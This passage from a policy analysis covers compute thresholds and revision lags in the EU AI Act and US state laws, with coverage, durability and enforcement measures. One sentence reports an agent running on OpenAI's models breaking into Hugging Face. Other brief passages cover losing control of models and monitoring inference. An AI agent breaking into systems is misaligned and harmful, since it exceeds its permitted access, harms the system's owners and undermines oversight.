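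Some evidence suggests that reasoning can make up for a model's smaller size. Ho and colleagues give o1-mini, a small reasoning model from September 2024, a score of 2.16 at its high setting, slightly above the 2.09 of the much larger GPT-4.5. The comparison may overstate o1-mini's overall ability, because benchmarks often test mathematics, programming and other problems whose answers are easy to check, which is where reasoning helps most. A single score also doesn't show the areas in which a larger model knows more.

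Ord acknowledged that many ways of using extra inference stop helping after a certain point, so a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the compute might waste most of it. He expected companies to push these limits back quickly, and noted that OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini without reaching a plateau. He also acknowledged that if each answer takes 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model.

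The expense of using a lot of compute to run a model makes widespread misuse harder, but it offers less protection against an attacker who needs the model for only a few tasks. The attacker could use an enormous amount of compute to find one serious software flaw while everyone else used the model normally. The developer would report the same training compute to the regulator whether or not this happened.

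Ord explains that adding inference to the legal total would create a different problem. A training threshold applies to a potentially dangerous model that the developer can identify before selling it. A threshold that included inference would depend on how each customer used the model, so the same model could exceed it when a laboratory ran it for days but not when a student asked one question. Ord suggests a possible compromise: the law would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, as well as smaller models, perhaps from 10^24, that were trained to use large amounts of inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and would leave fewer clear lines.

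In one of Ord's scenarios, training compute stays near GPT-4's level. But Grok 3 and Grok 4 were trained with far more, and developers also give large models more inference compute. The most capable models will therefore probably still be above 10^25 FLOP, but models below that threshold can come closer to them in capability than their training compute suggests.

### The defence of compute as a first filter

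Heim and Koessler defended compute only as a first filter, followed by tests of each model. An inaccurate filter can still be useful if its mistakes are easy to correct and it misses few dangerous models.

Compute's main advantage over tests is that developers know it early. Erben and colleagues think a company can usually tell one to three weeks before its final pre-training run that a model will exceed the threshold. Regulators could also check the company's figure against an estimate from the model's size and data. Erben and colleagues conclude that other measures available before release do worse on both points.

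When the threshold catches an ordinary model by mistake, the error is fairly easy to correct. The developer can send the Commission benchmark results or forecasts showing that the model is not among the most advanced. The developer has to prove this, and the duties still apply while the Commission decides. It can't argue that good safeguards make a powerful model exempt, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties. As more ordinary models cross the threshold, though, requests for what the Act calls an exception could become routine paperwork for developers and the Commission.

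A capable model below the threshold is harder to deal with, since its developer has no reason to notify the European Commission. The Commission can still place it in the top tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts, and the extra duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. But somebody first has to notice the model and show that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That usually happens after release, so the threshold loses its main advantage over testing.

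In the draft legal essay *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), Caputo doubts that this safety net would work well. He argues that nearly every major AI law assumes that larger pre-training runs drive progress. That assumption kept regulation simple, because only a few companies could afford such runs and officials could track their purchases of chips and energy. He calls the highest capability developers can reach through pre-training alone the "pretraining frontier". If companies advance beyond it by other means, more of them may build leading models, and officials will no longer know whom to watch. The Commission has too few staff to examine every general-purpose model, so in practice it would rely on the 10^25 figure as a cutoff, whatever the law allows.

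Later events support part of this argument. DeepSeek showed that a less familiar company could approach the frontier with modest training compute. Caputo also feared that the Act would miss the source of reasoning models' abilities unless someone stretched its phrase about cumulative training compute quite far. Six months later, the Commission adopted a broad reading that includes reinforcement learning and private synthetic data. This reading addressed much of his concern about training, but it did not address compute used after release.

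Erben and colleagues describe a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of its original compute. Reaching 80 per cent had previously required models of about 34 billion parameters, but small models have since come close with similar methods. These small models still seem to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across many subjects, and developers have tended to use efficiency gains to build better large models rather than to save compute. A general-purpose frontier model is therefore still likely to exceed the threshold, while a small model trained for one dangerous task could easily fall below it.

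*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) accepts training thresholds as a first check and asks what regulators could do about use after release. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, such as watching the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning for signs of misuse. For 15 of the 20, at least one major provider already uses the basic technology commercially. This is a low bar, because logging requests for accurate billing does not give regulators a system they can trust. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

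The same paper finds that these tools work mainly when the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very sophisticated. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and someone who can fine-tune a model can remove its built-in restrictions. The ratings also cover only models served by large commercial providers. A downloaded copy of R1 on a private computer is therefore beyond both the EU's training threshold and most of these controls. Monitoring is also more intrusive than counting training compute, because a regulator that wants to know how people use a model may need information about their questions.

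## How quickly are the thresholds themselves revised?

Lawmakers expected the compute thresholds to age and provided for updating them. The time an update takes is a second lag, which starts only when a threshold already exists:

revision lag = date the threshold changes − date officials or experts call it outdated

The EU's old threshold appeared to be still in force in early December 2026, 420 days after outside experts working for the Commission's Joint Research Centre had recommended a new figure. California's first official threshold review was due on 1 January 2027.

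People call a threshold outdated either because it covers too many ordinary models or because it misses efficient ones. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would address only the first complaint, and DeepSeek's R1 would fall from 40 per cent of the threshold to 4 per cent. Anyone who records a revision lag should therefore note which complaint the change addressed.

### How the EU can change its threshold

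Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold "when necessary". A delegated act lets the Commission change or supplement a law without repeating the full legislative process. The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the duty has no deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

The article names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could justify a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the figure, while better chips are a reason to raise it because they make large training runs cheaper. The Commission can also use this power to add benchmarks and other indicators, so it doesn't have to rely on compute alone.

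*Article 97*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, sets out the procedure for changing a threshold. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts a delegated act, and notifies the Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object. Either of them can extend this period by three months. Either can also block the act, but they can't amend it. The act can enter into force sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object. An objection in the Council needs a qualified majority, so France and Germany alone could not block a new threshold.

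A delegated act normally takes three to six months after adoption to enter into force, plus the time for drafting and consultation beforehand. If the Commission had adopted one on 4 December 2026, it would have entered into force in early March 2027, or in early June with a three-month extension. The AI Act itself took more than three years.

### Correcting the threshold one model at a time

The Commission can also move a single model into or out of the top tier without a delegated act. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer who contests the classification of a model above the threshold to send its arguments with the notification.

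The Commission can designate a model below the threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include benchmark results and the number of users. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new, objective and detailed reasons. After a refusal, it must wait another six months. These waits protect the AI Office from repeated requests, but the median record holder on the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps its lead for only about seven weeks, so a designated model may be well behind the frontier before its developer can ask for a reassessment.

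The Commission must also publish a list of top-tier models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it doesn't seem to have published one, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever designated a model below the threshold.

The Act's scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert". Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the top tier. It must give its reasons and the relevant facts. The Commission can then choose whether to use its powers to investigate.

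A simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The European Commission has appointed 60 experts, so 31 must agree. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that help build better AI systems. It held its second regular meeting, its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No alert seems to have become public after either meeting.

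### What has the Commission done since 2025?

The Commission was already considering a change before the threshold applied to any developer. On 30 July 2025, three days before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief member states on its plan to update the figure. The briefing was due on 18 September at the European AI Board, where national representatives meet. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and other experts also supported a revision, and wanted a way for developers to rebut the presumption. The Act already lets developers contest it, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier route.

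The Joint Research Centre's study by Erben and colleagues followed on 10 October 2025. It recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The study does not state the Commission's position, but the centre ran the expert group behind it in close collaboration with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. Officials may therefore have known about the recommendation months before the public.

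In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included the review of the threshold, according to an internal note seen by MLex, a regulatory news service, and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The rules of procedure for enforcement headed the list, and the Commission adopted them on 20 July. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority, though it was unclear whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026. The review could also end without a change to the threshold.

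*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by 9 April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The Commission would have had to adopt a delegated act by about 2 May for a new figure to be in force when its enforcement powers began on 2 August, unless the Parliament and the Council ended their scrutiny early.

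The table shows how the length of the open lag depends on its starting date.

| Possible start of the revision lag | Date | Days by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---:|
| Press report that the Commission planned an update | 30 July 2025 | 492 |
| Planned briefing of member states | 18 September 2025 | 442 |
| Study recommending 10^26 FLOP | 10 October 2025 | 420 |
| Press report that the review was a priority | 13 February 2026 | 294 |
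| Press report that the Commission had promised no update | 9 April 2026 | 239 |

The best starting date is 10 October 2025, because on that day named experts publicly called for a specific new figure. The July report shows earlier concern, but it relies on a journalist's account of plans the Commission could still drop. The two 2026 dates are too late, because the threshold's critics had already been waiting for months.

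The threshold was probably still 10^25 in December. The European Commission's text of Article 51, which includes all amendments up to 27 July 2026, gives that figure. A delegated act adopted soon afterwards could have entered into force by December, but none has been found.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, postponed some of the AI Act's other duties but did not change the threshold. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. The omission was probably deliberate, because Bertuzzi had reported in 2025 that the Commission preferred not to tie the threshold to its wider simplification of digital rules.

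The Commission had proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, so the EU took 231 days to pass a law amending dozens of articles. Over a longer period, the Commission did not change a single number that it could have changed under a much simpler procedure, so the delay has little to do with procedure. One plausible cause is disagreement over whether efficient models or small developers are the bigger problem, and another is that the Commission wanted better data. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office has received information from developers since 2025, so it should have a better count of large models than any outsider.

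### A scheme for regular revision

Erben and colleagues intended 10^26 as an initial threshold. They recommend that the enforcement authority review it twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved, and how much more efficient training has become. Training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so it roughly doubles in the six months between reviews, and the authority should allow for that growth when it sets each threshold.

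Under the EU's procedure, a new threshold takes three to six months to enter into force and would then have to last another six, so the Commission would have to look 9 to 12 months ahead. Compute grows by a factor of about three to five over that period, so doubling the threshold would not be enough.

If a threshold is raised slowly, growth in training compute can also offset the increase before it takes effect. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times as large in about 17 months. In October 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a tenfold increase, from 10^25 to 10^26. A delegated act adopted in early December 2026 would normally take effect around March 2027, 17 months after that recommendation. If growth continued at that rate, the largest runs would by then exceed 10^26 by the same factor as they exceeded 10^25 when the study came out.

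Reviews at fixed times are also predictable, so a developer could schedule a training run around one or disclose information selectively to influence the result. Erben and colleagues therefore lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent body with its own technical staff. Such a body could react quickly to a breakthrough, but developers might then face new duties without much warning. To limit this, Erben and colleagues suggest a minimum interval between ordinary changes, an emergency procedure for unexpected ones, and non-binding forecasts of where the threshold will be.

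Under the scheme, the authority should raise the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk in the models above it. If a dangerous capability spreads to models trained with less compute, the authority should use its other legal tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort. A lower threshold could cover many old models unless the law excluded those developed before a certain date.

This preference for raising the threshold depends partly on the uncertain premise that training compute grows faster than efficiency. The premise holds if efficiency improves threefold a year but fails if it improves tenfold, which is the best guess of Epoch AI's author. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that faster efficiency gains could require a lower threshold, and that experiments to measure these gains at frontier scale are prohibitively expensive. They ask whether regulators could fund smaller,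 targeted experiments.

### Review clauses in the United States

President Biden's executive order required the Commerce Department to regularly update the definition of covered models. The department kept the interim threshold of 10^26 operations in its proposed rule, and the threshold had not changed when President Trump revoked the order.

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold in SB 53. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due 459 days after Governor Newsom signed the law. If legislators acted on them in an ordinary bill in 2027, the change would usually take effect on 1 January 2028. The lag from recommendation to revision would then be about a year, although an urgency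 bill passed by a two-thirds majority could take effect sooner.

The threshold in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have been easier to adjust than SB 53's because a state agency would have set the compute figure by regulation from 2027. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's designation power, so California would need a new statute to cover a capable model that falls below the threshold, as GPT-5 probably did.

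The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned after his veto, advised policymakers to make sure they could replace the metric as well as update the number. This is sound advice, because updating the number would not help with gains from inference compute. The report discussed thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, a model's measured performance, and its impact, such as how many people use it. It found compute the most attractive of the cost measures, but advised combining it with other metrics for most purposes.

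SB 53 partly follows the advice. The Department of Technology can recommend a different metric, since its task covers the whole definition. But it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute does well on all three, which favours keeping it. The department must also consider federal and international thresholds.

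New York's RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must publish annual reports. Officials could use these reports to point out that the definition is outdated, but the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, so changing it would ordinarily require another act. Illinois's SB 315 is another state law to keep up to date, and if the states revise their definitions at different times, a developer could have duties for a model in one state but not in another.

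### Should the threshold go up, go down or stay?

A higher threshold helps smaller developers, who have fewer people to evaluate models and write reports. It also lets the AI Office concentrate on the most advanced models. But a tenfold increase in early 2025 would also have exempted some of the largest companies, including OpenAI and Google, which had no known model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

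That objection has weakened with time. If Epoch AI's median forecast is right, the 10^26 threshold was too high in 2025 to cover the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues have in mind, about right for much of 2026, and will be too low in 2027.

Lowering the threshold below 4 × 10^24 FLOP would cover R1, but also many models far from the frontier. Benchmarks would identify models like R1 more precisely, though only after training. The Commission could keep the compute threshold for early notice and use benchmarks to find capable models below it. It could set this out in the criteria for systemic risk, but as of February 2026 it had given those a lower priority.

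The argument for keeping the threshold fixed is that companies need to plan. According to Erben and colleagues, developers start planning the infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, which takes 2 to 6 months. Up to 18 months can therefore pass between the first plans and the finished model, enough time for three half-yearly revisions. This is a much stronger argument against lowering the threshold than against raising it, because lowering it could impose duties on a training run that is already under way, while raising it only removes them.

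If a threshold might be raised, a developer just above it has a reason to delay hiring evaluators. A review with no end date makes this worse, because the current threshold stays in force but companies can't be sure it will last.

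## Does a shorter lag mean better governance?

The EU had not changed its compute threshold 420 days after outside experts working for the Commission's research centre recommended a new one. The delay may have done little damage if the recommended figure was wrong, or if the AI Office spent the time collecting better data. The same uncertainty applies to every lag between a model's release and a law, because the length of a lag matters only through what happened during it and what the rule achieved afterwards.

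### Harm that a later rule can't undo

A long lag is most clearly a failure when it allows permanent harm. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into X over its Grok tool, after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform. According to Help Net Security, the AI Act's ban on systems that generate such material began only on 2 December 2026. A ban can make a company withdraw a tool, but nobody can retrieve images that people have already copied. Downloadable models cause a similar problem, because a developer later required to add safeguards can't add them to copies on other people's computers.

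However, the Commission opened that investigation under the Digital Services Act, which already applied in the months before the AI Act's ban. To show that a lag did damage, someone has to identify a harm that happened before a legal duty applied and show that the duty would have prevented it. The second step is usually harder. An agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, but we can't know whether the threat of a fine would have made OpenAI secure its test environment better.

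### What experts expected

Many specialists in European AI policy expect governments to fall behind. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that is meant to bring out disagreements between experts as well as agreement. The researchers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 members.

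In the first round, 18 of the 22 respondents (81 per cent) thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. This outcome was undesirable or very undesirable to 86 per cent. The respondents included eight academics, seven people from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, and five policymakers, but only two people from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may have produced more faith in formal regulation.

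The survey also asked for a forecast, and a forecast that governments will fall behind doesn't show how much harm that does. One respondent called the claim that regulation lags behind innovation "an old argument and not universally true", because regulation is meant to set out values that new technologies have to meet. Another comment was that many people saw the AI Act as rushed and premature even though it took years to draft. But respondents warned that if governments wait until everybody uses a technology, the market may settle into an unsafe state that is even harder to change.

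In the second round, the panel rated what would keep the AI Act useful as AI changes. Enough resources for enforcement came first. 84 per cent rated them important, and 67 per cent gave them the highest score. Updating the law through measures such as delegated acts followed at 78 per cent. A definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology got 61 per cent, and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under an authority's supervision, came last. The panel therefore cared more about what authorities do with the law after it passes than about how legislators wrote it.

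### What delay can buy

Waiting is worthwhile if legislators learn something in the meantime and use it to write a better rule:

value of waiting = yearly benefit of the improvement × years the rule lasts − harm an earlier rule would have prevented

Suppose that waiting a year produces a law that prevents five more units of harm per year than one passed now. If the law lasts ten years, the delay prevents 50 more units, so it is worthwhile unless the earlier law would have prevented more than 50 units during the wait. If the law lasts two years, the benefit of waiting falls to ten units. Nobody can supply these numbers for AI, but the example shows why a long wait makes more sense for a permanent law than for a temporary order. It assumes that legislators can't pass a rough version first and improve it later. If they can, they have much less reason to wait.

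The AI Act is an example of useful delay. If the EU had moved faster, it might have enacted the 2021 draft, which had no duties for general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act is another example. According to CSIS, an earlier version set a separate, lower cost threshold for distilled models, probably because of DeepSeek's R1. Legislators later removed that threshold, and CSIS thinks they realised that developers might use other techniques to make small but powerful models.

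Opponents can also use the time to weaken a bill. The RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations, but legislators dropped the requirement after fierce opposition. They also removed whistleblower protections and a ban on deploying high-risk models. Researchers therefore have to compare a bill's drafts, not just measure the length of the debate, to tell whether legislators were learning or giving in.

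In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act break the principle that a law should not favour one technical design over another. The thresholds are based on the assumption that larger training runs produce riskier models, which ties the law to one way of building AI. Meyers and colleagues add that companies and officials will spend effort working out whether a model passes the threshold, or gaming it, when they should be examining the model's risks.

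Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as a measure that is easier to check and harder to game. But nobody knows that number before release, and Claude Mythos Preview would have scored low on it because Anthropic gave access only to selected partners. Amazon and Microsoft, which both develop AI models, gave the project support or input, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the paper. Meyers and colleagues concede that the threshold helped the EU get started without long discussions about more complicated criteria. The EU got a cruder rule sooner, which is reasonable if the Commission later replaces or corrects it.

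### Did companies change before they had to?

A long lag does less harm if companies already behave as the law will require. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a good test case. Independent experts wrote it to help developers comply with the AI Act, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties began to apply and 388 days before it could enforce them. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary, but according to the European Commission, companies that sign and follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways.

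Kroet (2025) reports that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code, by 1 August 2025. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, including Google, IBM and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had still signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still not on the list. The Act's duties also apply to these companies if they offer models in the EU, but they have to show compliance without the Code.

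Signing the Code is only a promise, so what companies did afterwards is better evidence. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a summary of the content used for training. The Act requires this whether or not the company signed the Code, and the AI Office published a template on 24 July 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and had found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. They write that no major developer had published one, although many had released updated models. Some of these updates may legally count as versions of older models, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. Even so, the duty had produced very little visible compliance after five months without enforcement.

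Signatories also don't seem much more open than other companies. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, includes 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories scored slightly higher on average, almost entirely because they documented the permitted uses of their models better. Companies that sell access to a model need such documents anyway, so the Code may not have contributed to the difference. Signatories did not disclose more about training data or computing costs.

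Signatories also weren't clearly more willing to report to outside researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, received reports from only seven companies, down from 14 in 2024. Meta submitted one despite refusing to sign the Code, while Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed but did not submit reports. But the index assessed models that were current in May 2025, before the Commission published the Code, so it can't show whether signing changed what companies disclosed.

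These comparisons could also miss changes that companies made in private. Under the Code, signatories give the AI Office a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage serious risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contrasts this with California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish theirs. The strongest sign of changed conduct in Europe was also private at first. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about security incidents before the public knew. But the law required them to report such incidents, so this does not show that the Code changed their conduct.

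### Which came first, the rule or the practice?

Even if companies' safety frameworks match the rules, the rules may not have caused them. CSIS describes a "coevolution" in which governments and companies developed similar ideas at the same time. Yoshua Bengio supported California's SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and the report that Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Many of the same companies and campaign groups took part in both California and the EU. CSIS therefore doubts that other governments simply copied the EU, and notes that Biden's executive order influenced negotiators in Brussels.

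If CSIS is right, the date of a law is a poor guide to when practice changed. A developer might have written its safety framework two years before a law required one, partly because it expected the law. A study that measured only the legal lag would miss those two years of voluntary practice. But attributing every framework to the law would exaggerate the law's effect.

Measures that everyone accepts can also be weak. CSIS calls them a minimum common denominator and cites several poor grades for what companies do in practice. In a SaferAI rating, the best company scored 34 per cent for risk management maturity. The Future of Life Institute found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A law that only copies existing practice may therefore change very little.

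CSIS uses Claude Mythos Preview to show why voluntary restraint is not enough. Anthropic chose not to release the model publicly, but CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled that choice and that another company might have decided differently. The claim that no authority could have compelled it now looks too strong, because two months later the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic restrict access to two other models. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the European Commission has also been able to restrict access to a model since August 2026.

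### Coverage

A study that reports lag should report three other measures beside it: coverage, durability and use. Coverage is the share of frontier models whose developers have binding duties for them:

coverage = frontier releases under binding duties ÷ all frontier releases

The answer depends on which models are included, so a study has to publish its list. The table uses eight models that have each held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It includes only the AI Act's basic duties for general-purpose models, because the Commission has not published a list of models in the top tier. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

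| Model | Release | Duties applied at release | Enforceable at release | Enforceable on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | No | No | No |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | No | No | No |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | No | No | No |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | No | No | No |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
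| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Coverage** | | **4 of 8 (50%)** | **1 of 8 (12.5%)** | **4 of 8 (50%)** |

Half of the models had duties from the day of release, but the Commission could enforce those duties from the start for only one model (12.5 per cent of the total). For GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5, it had to wait 360, 257 and 54 days respectively. Both percentages are needed to show this delay and the duties that law-abiding companies already had during it.

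The table treats every entry as a new model. If OpenAI built GPT-5 on a model it had already put on the market, it might argue that the later deadline applies, which would reduce coverage at release to three of eight. The table also contains only models from companies that signed the Code. Adding DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, would lower coverage at release to four of nine.

Ranking governance responses by coverage can reverse their ranking by lag. Duties under Biden's executive order applied 552 days before those in the AI Act, but the order apparently covered no models on this list, because no model released while it was in force is known to have exceeded its threshold.

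### Durability

Durability is the number of days that duties stay in force. By 4 December 2026, the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had been in force for 489 days and SB 53's for 337. These are minimum values because both sets of duties were still in force. The duties in Biden's order have ended, and they lasted at most 358 days.

Legislators can also postpone duties before they begin, which a count from the application date would miss. Help Net Security reports that amendments to the AI Act moved the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The dates for general-purpose models' duties did not change. A study should therefore record how long duties last and how often their start dates change.

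Ojanen and colleagues draw on research by the legal scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, who argues that a law's long-term success depends mainly on whether politicians remain committed to it. The EU's telecommunications rules adapted to new technology, but legislators gradually became less committed to applying them flexibly. A law can also last because nobody has fixed it, as with the EU's compute threshold, so a high value for durability is a good sign only if the rule still serves its purpose.

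### Use

Use means the number and type of formal actions that authorities take to enforce the duties, such as requests for information, evaluations, orders and fines. In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission sent several requests for information but apparently imposed no fines.

A low count of enforcement actions is hard to interpret without knowing how many breaches there were. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. If the office published how many reports it received, outsiders could compare that number with the number of actions it took. Ten actions would suggest an active authority if there had been 12 credible complaints, but not if there had been 500.

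The count also leaves out informal supervision. According to Mondaq, the requests about training data went to companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. If a company fixed a problem during those talks, the count would not include it, even though supervision had worked. Actions also vary widely in effect. The Commission's requests to more than 30 companies did not take any model off the market, while one letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide.
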